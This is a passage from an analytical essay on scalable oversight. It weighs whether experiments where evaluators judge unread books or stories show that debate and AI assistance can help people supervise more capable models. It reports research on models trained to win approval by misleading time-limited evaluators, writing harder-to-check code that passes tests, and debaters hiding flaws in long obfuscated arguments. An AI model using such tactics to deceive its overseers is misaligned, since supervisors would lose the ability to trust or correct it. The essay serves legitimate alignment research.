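OpenAI's experiment is especially open to this objection because both groups came from the same workforce. Its better-informed group were labelers who had spent 12 hours or more with a book, whereas the clinicians in Cotra's medical example know things that a layperson would need years to learn. One commenter on Cotra's proposal recommended creating a less capable group in this way, by giving capable people too little time or withholding relevant facts. According to the objection, that imitates the wrong problem. Skipping a page and being unable to understand it may lead to the same mistake, but a page reference helps only the person who skipped it.

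### Why somebody has to be able to check

One reply is that the people who read the books supply the ground truth, so the experiment would be impossible if nobody could check the summaries.

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal and saw some value in this kind of check, though he is usually very pessimistic about AI safety proposals. He restated the problem as building a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, in a field where people who are harder to fool can check the answers. He added that the check works only if researchers don't repeat it too often or use too capable a system. With enough attempts, they might settle on a method that passes by chance, and a capable enough system might fool both groups.

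The reply is correct, but it shows only that somebody must be able to check the work, not that the evaluators must be able to do so after a weekend of reading. For example, clinicians can check medical advice that laypeople still could not judge after a month of study.

This difference affects how much the oversight method has to accomplish, even if a defender of books might call it one of degree because a layperson could go to medical school. An evaluator who looks up the right page of a novel often knows as much about the disputed event as someone who has read the whole book, while a layperson who looks up the right page of a pathology textbook may understand little more than before. Researchers chose a task that evaluators could learn to judge in 12 hours because it was cheap; the need for ground truth did not require that choice.

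### When "cannot afford to" becomes "cannot"

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave a different reply in 2024. He thinks discussions of scalable oversight focus too much on extremely capable systems whose actions have subtle properties that people cannot understand. For him, the central case is work that evaluators could judge but don't have time to. AI systems will take a great many actions, and people could eventually understand any one of them if they investigated it for long enough. On this view, scalable oversight aims to get better judgments from the same amount of human time, or equally good ones from less.

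His argument depends on the budget for each action. Suppose a developer has H hours of reviewers' time for N actions, and a proper check of one action takes c hours. The average budget per action is

b = H / N

If c is no greater than b, the reviewers can check every action. If c is between b and H, they can check any particular action but not all of them. If c is greater than H, they cannot check even one action with the entire budget.

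For example, reviewers with 10,000 hours to check a million actions have 36 seconds per action. If each action takes as long to check as a novel takes to read, they can properly check about 830, or fewer than one in a thousand.

Shlegeris accepts that if a single check would exceed the project's whole budget, it doesn't matter whether people could complete it with unlimited time. But he doesn't expect the first dangerous systems to be that far ahead of people. He finds it very plausible that reviewers with only a realistic share of the budget would miss one of these systems' dangerous actions, but implausible that they would miss it if they spent the whole budget on it.

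A novel clearly falls in the middle range, where people can check any one item but not all of them. Twelve hours is a long time to spend on one label but a trivial part of a large project's budget. Defenders of book tasks therefore can't rely on cases where checking is so expensive that it is effectively impossible. They can still use Shlegeris's argument. If the main purpose of oversight is to make each hour of human attention go further, then a method that saves labor has succeeded, even if a determined reader could still check the result.

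He also distinguishes two ways an oversight process can be too slow. With low throughput, reviewers cannot produce enough labels of the required quality within the budget. With high latency, each label arrives too late. For example, an AI agent might have to wait while somebody reviews a potentially catastrophic action, and some kinds of training work less well when feedback is delayed.

Checking more novels and checking each novel faster require different solutions. A developer who hires ten times as many readers can check ten times as many novels, but each verdict still takes 12 hours. Ten readers could split one novel and finish in little more than an hour, but none of them would have read the whole book. OpenAI's experiment dealt with throughput, the number of novels checked. Its readers rated finished summaries, so a rating was just as useful a week later.

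A point raised in the discussion that followed Shlegeris's argument supports the objection. If larger models learn more from each label, developers may do best to buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each, in which case they might pay people to read the book.

Another participant asked what it means to understand a single action. A left turn in a maze is easy to understand as a movement, but nobody can tell whether it is a good move without knowing the rest of the route. Similarly, understanding every page of a novel does not guarantee that a reader can judge a statement about the whole book, as the labelers' ratings of individual steps and whole summaries showed. Still, people who read a whole novel usually can judge such a statement, so this point complicates the objection but does not refute it.

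### Evaluators who ran out of time

Another reply is that too little time can be dangerous even when the work is easy to understand. The main evidence is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training made a model better at convincing people but not much more accurate. The evaluators had three minutes for a passage that would take about 20 minutes to read at the speed of OpenAI's labelers, but readers with no time limit could answer the same questions.

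The evaluators were reasonably careful and well chosen. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 native English speakers, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors or college students, and paid them $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They judged answers to 250 questions, written by the model before or after training, without knowing which version had written each answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. They used the full three minutes for both versions. Depending on the reward model, 71% or 76% of them made more errors when judging the trained model's answers, so a few gullible people cannot account for the result.

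In the programming test, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The share of programs they approved was 14.3 percentage points higher for the trained model than for the original, although the trained model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They also spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540 for the original.

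In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct output instead of output that people were likely to approve. The model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

It is harder to say how much of the problem came from the time limit, because no evaluators judged the trained model's arguments with unlimited time. The readers who established the right answers saw only the passages, and a persuasive case for the wrong answer might have misled some of them. One of the reward models had also learned from people who were told to do their best without a time limit, and training with it still produced a misleading model. The experiment shows that the feared failure can occur on a task people can do, but it doesn't show that lack of time was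 the only cause.

The programs also show that training can make a model's work harder to check, which weakens the idea that anyone with a free weekend can do it. Incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic than those from the original model, which made them harder to read. The students relied more on running tests, and the faulty programs passed those tests. A model that summarizes novels can similarly learn to write vague claims that take longer to check, or to avoid the kinds of claims that evaluators usually look up.

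*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a later study of invented references, describes the experiment as the closest earlier result to its own. A reference is about as easy to check as anything a model writes, because the reader can look it up. Yet the study reports that standard evaluations missed the failure they exist to catch, and notes that research in an unrelated area found the same. The study measured the behavior of open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much better human judges would do with more time.

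### Whether methods that pass would keep working

Even if saving labor is valuable, the objection still applies when researchers use their results as evidence about systems that no human can check. Cotra, however, thought that techniques which help less capable people match more capable ones have a good chance of continuing to work when no better-informed group is left. If similar tools succeeded in several fields and for people at several levels of ability, without using any of the experts' knowledge, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working when a model improves from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them.

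This claim concerns a small step and depends on a pattern across many experiments. Researchers can easily produce part of that pattern with unread books, by giving similar evaluators ten minutes, an hour or six hours and checking whether a method helps all of them. But these groups differ only in time, so a consistent result would be weak evidence about evaluators who differ in what they can understand.

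Yudkowsky thought that anyone who relied on such a pattern would have to list the conditions that held during the experiments but might not hold later. The model may have been too weak to understand human psychology in detail. The training may have searched only lightly for answers that people like, and stronger training would find more ways to fool them. A very capable system may also change the world so much that it faces situations unlike those in which researchers tested it. Yudkowsky objected to treating the experiments' success as a solution, though he did not consider them useless.

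These doubts apply to OpenAI's book experiment. GPT-3 had little ability to predict what a particular labeler would overlook, and it summarized the test books under much the same conditions as the training books. A good result under those conditions does not rule out a bad one from a model that is better at predicting its judges.

Commenters on Cotra's proposal raised problems that more capable evaluators might not solve. One compared sandwiching to a business owner who doesn't know the law drafting a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter argued that people have faced this problem for centuries, yet an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually still get a better one. The commenter also worried that people often don't understand their own goals well enough to ask the right questions. Another pointed out that people largely agree on how to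 judge medical advice, so success with it would not show how to supervise work when they disagree about how to judge it.

Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, had the more practical concern that researchers who tried to make a model useful at one task would spend most of their time on engineering specific to that task. He would have preferred them to work on getting GPT-3 to answer honestly. Cotra replied that such projects might mostly correct errors that people can easily notice, and Hubinger found this fairly persuasive. OpenAI's procedure for dividing books by length is an example of task-specific engineering, since it solves a problem that few other tasks have in the same form.

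### How a judge can check a long argument by reading one step

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers could say exactly when saving labor is enough. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a result of this kind for debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. A co-author has described the paper as "the purest quantitative situation for debate", meaning the judge's only problem is the amount of work.

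The setup has a task with T steps, two debaters, A and B, and a verifier who can ask for human judgments. A carries out the task and writes down every step. B looks for a mistake and, if there is one, gives its location. The verifier checks only that step. If the step depends on human judgment, the verifier asks a person. B wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise A wins. An honest A passes this check. If A is dishonest, at least one step must contain a mistake that an honest B can find.

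The method is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge has an unreasonable amount to do. If each human judgment concerns a piece of text of length l, the costs grow as follows:

- Work for an honest debater: O(T log T)
- Work for the verifier: O(l log T)
- Human judgments: O(1)

Big-O notation describes how fast an amount of work grows, ignoring constant factors. O(1) means the number of human judgments does not increase with the length of the task. The honest debater does only somewhat more work than the task requires, and can win even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

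In the earlier example, the claim is that the heroine of a novel never goes home. A goes through the novel's 217 passages and states for each that she does not go home in it. B reads the same passages and objects to number 143. The judge reads only that passage, which takes about 2.5 minutes instead of the nine hours needed for the whole novel. If the novel were ten times as long, the judge would still read only one passage.

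The paper also covers questions on which people give different answers. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If B disputes this, the verifier asks several people and compares their answers with the prediction. The number of people required grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in human judgments can affect the final answer. The method saves nothing if K is as large as the square root of T. The constants in the proof are so large that the protocol as published would require millions of ratings to settle one dispute, even with K equal to 1. The theorem shows how the number of ratings grows and should not be used to estimate how many would be needed in practice.

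Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the judge's reading even more strictly, in bits. They represent a question as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations. A writes down the result of every operation, and B identifies one that does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with s operations, the judge has to read at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

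The logarithm counts the bits the judge needs to read the location B gives, and the other three bits are the disputed result and its two inputs. For a million operations, the total is about 23 bits. If an answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits, which is still very few. So the judge doesn't have to read a whole text to decide a question that depends on all of it, provided that the debaters have read it.

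This weakens the contrast between saving labor and extending judgment. If an argument has a billion steps and each takes a minute to check, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to check them all. That person could understand every step, so the method only saves labor, but it saves enough that people can supervise work no one could check alone.

But Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a limit consistent with the objection: their theorems cover only work that a person could have verified by reading the complete record. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and they leave open what happens when people are wrong about some kinds of questions. If readers consistently misunderstand a certain kind of scene, B gains nothing by pointing to one. Debate also needs a competent opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies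 proofs by a single AI system, notes that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able systems, one of which is truthful.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

The guarantee also depends on B being able to find the mistake. In 2020, the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that debaters often can't. In debates they organized between people, a dishonest debater could make a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side could tell which step was wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

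Their simplest example is a very large number that is known not to be prime. A mathematical test can show this quickly without finding any of the number's factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger than X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two statements is false, but to say which one, they might have to find a factor, which could take longer than any available computer can run.

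Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would succeed, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more concerned about debates on physics problems, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. The dishonest debater broke a false claim into several plausible ones, then broke those down further, until the error was hidden among many reasonable-looking statements. The honest debater could only say there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long argument that is entirely correct.

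Spot checks help even less here than with a summary, because a judge who checks 20 random steps out of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of finding a single wrong one. A judge who checked every step of a short physics argument might still succeed, but if the argument is too long to check in full, the judge has no reliable way to decide whether it is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust such an argument only if it would take many errors to make it wrong.

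Their evidence came from a small group of people working on physics questions. Barnes said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments. Even so, one dishonest strategy that worked against knowledgeable opponents was enough to show that a judge who understands every step may still reach the wrong conclusion.

Novels offer unusually few opportunities for this strategy. If a debater falsely claims that the heroine never goes home, an honest opponent can find the scene by reading the book once. Finding the error takes about as long as making the argument, whereas finding the factors of a large number can take vastly longer than claiming that it has none. A claim that she marries out of pity, supported by 40 scenes that each make it slightly more likely, would be closer to the factoring example. An experienced reader may be sure the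 interpretation is wrong without being able to name one scene that the debater has misread. Barnes thought debate was probably poorly suited to this sort of knowledge, which comes from seeing many examples rather than from a series of steps.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a partial remedy. One debater still divides the problem into smaller claims, but the other now estimates the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The rules limit how far a hidden flaw can distort those estimates. This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't settle whether people can judge such debates well.

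### What a result with books cannot show

The objection is right that a reader can understand every page of a novel, and this limits what researchers can conclude. If evaluators with an AI assistant reached the same verdicts in one hour that readers reach in 12, that would be a major improvement for a developer with thousands of books to check. But it would not show that the assistant could help people judge a step they still did not understand after reading it.

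Another limit is that an assisted evaluator can do no better than agree with the readers when their verdict is the ground truth. If the assistant helps someone notice a detail that the readers missed, the resulting correct answer counts as a mistake. A test scored this way can measure how much labor a method saves, but not whether it leads to better judgment than the readers had.

Researchers could partly answer this objection by having several careful readers establish the answers together, as QuALITY did. They could then compare assisted evaluators with individual readers who had no help and no time limit. If the assisted evaluators agreed with the group's answers more often than the individual readers did, saved labor could not explain the difference, because the individual readers had as much time as they wanted.

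## Whether results from unread texts carry over to harder judgments

A commenter on Cotra's proposal recommended giving capable people too little time, or withholding facts from them, but also had reservations about the idea. One reason for doubt is that a few well-chosen quotations might supply missing information without making up for a lack of ability.

The best evidence on whether results from unread texts carry over to harder judgments comes from a series of studies with short stories, and from later studies in which the judge could see the whole problem but was worse at solving it.

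### QuALITY and its short stories

Most of the early studies used QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), the question set from Wen and colleagues' experiment. Most of the texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and each question has four possible answers. According to Bowman and colleagues, a college-educated adult who is fluent in English should be able to answer the questions after reading the story thoroughly, which takes 15 to 30 minutes.

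Some people in the QuALITY study also had only 45 seconds with each story. They had strong incentives to answer correctly but often failed, which suggests that a keyword search or two is not enough. Researchers who use QuALITY therefore know the right answers in advance, and they also know that careful readers succeed where hurried ones often fail.

Stories also take much less time to read than novels. One of OpenAI's labelers spent 12 hours reading a test book, and could have read 24 to 48 stories in that time. But few adults would struggle to read for half an hour, so researchers have to make the task harder by limiting the judge's time with the story or hiding it. A judge with limited time can still look things up in the story, while one who never sees it depends entirely on what others choose to reveal.

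### Arguments that added nothing to quotations

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with each story in an early test of debate, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They thought competing explanations might be most useful when people cannot readily find the answer themselves, as with dense technical text that requires expert knowledge, or long text in which anyone could find the answer given enough time. They chose to study long text.

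The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. Each writer received a question and one answer to defend, which might be right or wrong. They argued for it in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

The 194 judges then chose between a right and a wrong answer. They had either the story alone, the story with both writers' quotations, or the story with the quotations and arguments. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the story. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had passed two separate tests of how tempting it was. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The order was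 the same on the remaining questions.

So judges benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments. In a survey afterward, 21 of 91 judges said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them, at least after a while. The time limit was harsh, but accuracy was almost the same in pilot tests with limits between 60 and 120 seconds.

Another possible explanation was that the writers had not responded to one another. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by hiring ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They selected the better half of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges with the story and quotations chose correctly 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% for those who also saw the arguments and 72.2% after they read the rebuttals. Judges could decline to answer, and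 the researchers repeated the test with a stronger incentive to do so when unsure. The arguments had no significant effect under either incentive.

The comparison group already had the quotations and had access to the story, so the experiments tested what an argument adds to evidence that someone has already found. They did not test how much an argument and its evidence together would help a person who had neither.

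### Help from a model that had the story

Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes per question and a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. The assistant's input included the full story, but participants had to decide what to ask. The study also used MMLU, a set of school, university and professional exam questions, many of which require specialized knowledge. This allows a rough comparison between people who lacked time to read and people who lacked subject knowledge.

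| | Story questions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Participants with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Estimate for untimed readers or experts | 93.5% | 90.0% |

Every question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. The model's help closed about 63% of the gap between unaided participants and untimed readers on the story questions, and about 55% of the gap between unaided participants and experts on the exam questions. The similarity of these figures is encouraging early evidence that results with stories carry over to other kinds of difficulty.

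Other figures from the study are less encouraging. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence, the model's help raised the vote's accuracy from 50% to 86% on the stories, but only from 66% to 78% on the exams. They also measured calibration error, the average difference between how confident people were and how often they were right. With the model's help, this error fell from 17 percentage points to 7 on the stories but rose from 6 to 12 on the exams.

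The participants' notes suggest a reason. With a story, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, or searched the text for a distinctive term the model had mentioned, such as "radium gun". They could then read the passage and decide whether the model had understood it. With an exam question, they had no text to search and were not allowed to use the web. They asked for facts and definitions one at a time, or asked whether each option was true, restarting the conversation each time. These methods can expose inconsistent answers but not an error the model makes every time, and participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

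The study was small, with four participants and 100 questions for each condition. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, whereas supervisors of a more capable system could not. Exam questions can be hard because a person lacks a fact they could look up if the rules allowed it, such as the date of a treaty, or because of something closer to an ability gap, such as being unable to follow a calculus problem. The accuracy figures for the exam don't separate the two.

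### Judges who never see the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let their judges open the story. They recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced in competitive debate, as both debaters and judges. They used QuALITY's hard questions, which most people given 45 seconds had answered wrongly and all untimed readers had answered correctly. They analyzed only the questions that required more than a sentence or two of the story to answer, since a single quotation could easily settle the others.

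In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were exact. The judge could ask questions, and after each round either gave a final verdict or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who remains at 50% scores −1 before any penalty. Moving from 90% to 95% on the correct answer adds about 0.08, which is just enough to justify another round. Without a penalty, the debaters could eventually have quoted the whole story, and the judge would no longer have lacked anything.

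Judges were right in 84% of debates. The researchers estimated that the best possible result was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Judges started with almost no idea which answer was right, and their initial probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, or fewer than a thousand characters.

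For comparison, other judges questioned a single person who had read the story, an arrangement called consultancy. These judges were right in 74% of cases. Consultants had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, and when they did, they fooled the judge 40% of the time. The most common cause of error, present in 52% of mistaken verdicts, was that the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent who had read the story could have quoted that evidence.

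Debate's advantage over consultancy, 84% to 74%, was only just statistically significant. The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy months after they began collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed during that time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the advantage disappeared, with 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. In debates, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations.

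Models soon did better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4 Turbo to write 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most likely to convince. Judges again saw only the debate. A program checked each quotation against the story, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 78% with a single consultant and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

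In earlier work, people with access to the text scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. Khan and colleagues selected clearer questions and expected people who read the stories to do better on them. Model judges scored 48% without help, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate, but 92.5% when they could read the story.

More persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate, because picking persuasive arguments helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Wen and colleagues later found a similar problem when they trained a single model to win approval.

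These are the strongest results in favor of judging unread texts through debate, but the gap between judges and debaters was almost entirely one of information. Khan and colleagues describe their judges as lacking the text but otherwise as capable as the debaters, and GPT-4 Turbo served as both debater and judge in some debates. The 28-point improvement for human judges therefore shows only that debaters can convey enough of a story for someone who hasn't read it to answer a question about it.

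### What a verified quotation supplies

The experiments give mixed results on whether debate helps, but they show fairly consistently that quotations do. Parrish and colleagues' first judges did best with quotations alone. GPT-4's debates in 2023 were poor partly because it quoted so little. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the most common reason for a mistaken verdict after a debate was that the honest side argued weakly, usually because it had chosen the wrong passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that judges in Khan's study who saw only the quotations did better than those who also saw the arguments.

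The human debates are a partial exception. Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5%, yet their judges were less accurate, so more quotation is not always better. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the one passage that matters, whereas in a debate the opponent has a reason to find it.

The software that verifies quotations searches the story for the quoted words and marks them as genuine if it finds them. Khan and colleagues regard this check as essential, because otherwise a debater could invent a different plot in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge without the story could not tell. But the software does not check whether a quotation supports the conclusion. The judge has to work that out, and can usually do so when the text is a science fiction story written for a general audience.

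A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a judge must choose between two answers. Let a be the chance that the judge sees the decisive facts, and u the chance that the judge draws the right conclusion after seeing them. Otherwise the judge guesses, and is right half of the time:

P(correct) = au + (1 − au)/2 = 1/2 + au/2

For a judge who cannot see the story, a is close to 0 and accuracy is about 50%. If quotations raise a to 0.9 and the judge draws the right conclusion from them 95% of the time, accuracy rises to about 93%. Now consider a judge who has the whole problem but draws the right conclusion only 20% of the time. In this case a is already 1 and accuracy is 60%. Better quotations can't improve it, because the judge has no missing facts for them to supply. Only help that increases u would make a difference. (Real judges can also be misled into doing worse than a guess, which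 the model ignores.)

The patient with a brain scan is in this second position. Suppose two AI systems disagree about whether the scan shows a tumor, and each highlights part of the image. Software could confirm that the highlighted areas come from her scan, but she already has the scan. She needs to know whether a gray patch of that shape is dangerous, and she can't learn that from the image.

Other kinds of evidence might help her. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates about mathematics could use simulators and debates about physics could refer to experimental data. They also note that some of a model's knowledge may be hard to cite or to verify with any tool. Kenton and colleagues are more skeptical and doubt that supervisors of very capable systems will have anything as convenient as a program that certifies quotations.

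### A direct comparison of the two gaps

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of gap with the same methods and models. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to a choice between two answers. In three sets, including QuALITY, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same material as the debaters. The ninth set combined text with images, and the judge saw both.

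All debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's strongest model in the study. The judges were that model and three weaker ones. This table shows how judges did after a debate, compared with answering alone:

| Judge | Judge cannot see the text | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | More accurate | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
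| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | More accurate | Less accurate |

Debate had a clear advantage with three of the four judges when the text was hidden from them. When the judges could see everything, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most relevant judges for scalable oversight, since they were weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them. They conclude that debate gave these two judges little or no benefit when they already had all the material.

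For the hidden texts, the researchers also let judges read the article and answer without a debate. Every judge, including the weakest, did best this way. This fits the idea that the debates partly made up for missing information, since judges who could read the text didn't need debaters to select from it.

GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, appeared in both forms. In the version with hidden text, the debaters received an expert's explanation of the correct answer and could quote from it. In the other version, nobody had the explanation. This comparison usefully changes what the debaters know while keeping the question the same, but the explanation also makes their work much easier. A debate with the explanation resembles supervising an AI system that already has a trustworthy source. Such a source would be missing at the frontier of a science.

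Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly despite having all the material. Half came from a set of logic exercises that give statements such as "Fae is a cat" and ask whether a conclusion follows. In 11 of these 12, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use the objection. This is what we would expect from the simple model when the problem is u rather than a. The judge was as capable as the debaters, though, so these errors show how help can fail but don't measure the size of an ability gap.

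The comparison has other weaknesses. Judges who cannot see the text start close to guessing, while those who see everything may already answer many questions correctly, so some of the difference between the two columns may come from how much room each group had to improve. Kenton and colleagues suspect that language models are usually trained in ways that prepare them to answer questions directly but not to judge debates. If so, some judges may have done poorly because the format was unfamiliar. All of the judges were models, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done.

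Debate beat consultancy when the judge saw everything, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. They therefore also looked at cases where the consultant could defend the answer it thought was right. When the text was hidden from the judge, this consultant was right 88% of the time, and judges who heard only the consultant were more accurate overall than judges who heard a debate. But they usually accepted its answer even when it was wrong. Judges caught many more of these errors when a second debater argued against the first. A supervisor mainly needs help when the AI is wrong, so overall accuracy can favor a method that would work badly for oversight.

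Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive when the texts were hidden from the judges, but the pattern was much less clear when judges could see everything. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters for information they cannot get themselves. The favorable trend in Khan and colleagues' study, which used only QuALITY, may therefore reflect the hidden texts more than debate in general.

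Unlike those two studies, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained its debaters on the outcomes of their debates. Judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. In one version, each debater spoke only once, so the judge saw the same format as when reading two independent consultants. Judges were equally accurate with debaters and consultants before training, but more accurate with debaters by the midpoint, which suggests that the incentive to beat an opponent had made the models' arguments more useful. Better debaters could help with either gap, because they might choose better evidence or explain it more clearly.

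### Newer models on problems the judge can see

The models in these experiments are several generations old, so their accuracy is mainly of historical interest. The distinction between missing information and missing ability does not depend on the models, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested it with newer ones in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They gave a weaker judge the complete problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all of which a program can grade.

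The format was simpler than in most earlier studies. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solved the problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, assessed whether the solution was right and argued accordingly. The judge then accepted or rejected the solution. The comparison condition had no critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, which removes the weakness in consultancy that Kenton and colleagues described.

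Debate helped in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the judges' macro-F1 scores rose by 14.0 to 15.7 percentage points under the main instructions. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a judge recognizes correct and incorrect solutions. The other two pairings showed no significant change. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, with the share accepted falling by 7.3 to 10 points. In training, this would mean rewarding fewer wrong answers.

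Some of the differences in ability were large. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The critic still raised the judge's score by 14.0 points. Nothing was hidden from this judge, so debate can help even without hidden text.

Elasky and colleagues think the critic must offer a "usable advantage" for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just noting that the critic disagrees. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was about as good as the judge at evaluating solutions, and the judge checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken.

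The critics in the successful pairings often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail. Such an input works somewhat like a quotation, because the judge might never have found it but can follow what the program does with it. It also does more than a quotation, because the judge could see the program from the start and the critic found a consequence of it that the judge had missed. In the simple model, this help raises u by replacing a conclusion the judge could not reach with one that takes less skill to confirm.

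A critic's evidence helps only if the judge can confirm it. A programmer who cannot write a sorting algorithm may still recognize that a list is out of order. A patient looking at her own brain scan has no comparable test, since somebody would have to explain why a gray patch matters and she could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. The study's judges were weaker than the models they judged but could still check some of the evidence, so the results are weak evidence of how a judge would do without being able to follow the critic's best evidence.

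Elasky and colleagues are cautious about their explanation because it rests on only five pairings. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful case, so the study cannot show whether one alone would be enough. Programs can grade these tasks, so it is also unclear whether the same approach works for research proposals or other work without a clear standard of success. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues had already seen no benefit from extra rounds, whether or not the text was hidden.

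### Questions about novels that no quotation settles

Results from texts the judge has not read are most likely to carry over to harder judgments when the method helps the judge find something they can then check. For example, finding the decisive page in a novel is similar to finding an input that makes a program fail, so success at the first is modest evidence about the second. It is weak evidence about tasks where every available check requires the skill the judge lacks.

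Novels could provide somewhat stronger evidence than short stories because more questions about them depend on the whole text. About half of Karpinska and colleagues' claim pairs did. To help evaluators judge these claims, an assistant would have to do more than supply a passage. It might have to connect 40 scenes into an argument about why the heroine married, and the evaluator would have to decide whether the argument was sound. Verified quotations would provide less protection here, since quotations from all 40 scenes could be genuine and still mislead.

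Researchers could test whether an assistant does more than retrieve passages by keeping Parrish and colleagues' comparison and giving some evaluators only the quotations. They could also report results separately for claims that a single passage can settle and those that depend on the whole book. If the assistant's explanations improved judgments of the whole-book claims more than the quotations alone did, the assistant must have helped by doing more than finding evidence.

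## What changes when the model has read the book

An assistant can connect 40 scenes of a novel only if it can take in all of them, which GPT-3 could not do. The versions Wu and colleagues used had a context window of 2,048 tokens, less than 2% of an average novel. The labelers worked from the same short pieces as the model, so neither the model nor the person judging it had read the book.

### Supervising a model that sees no more than its supervisor

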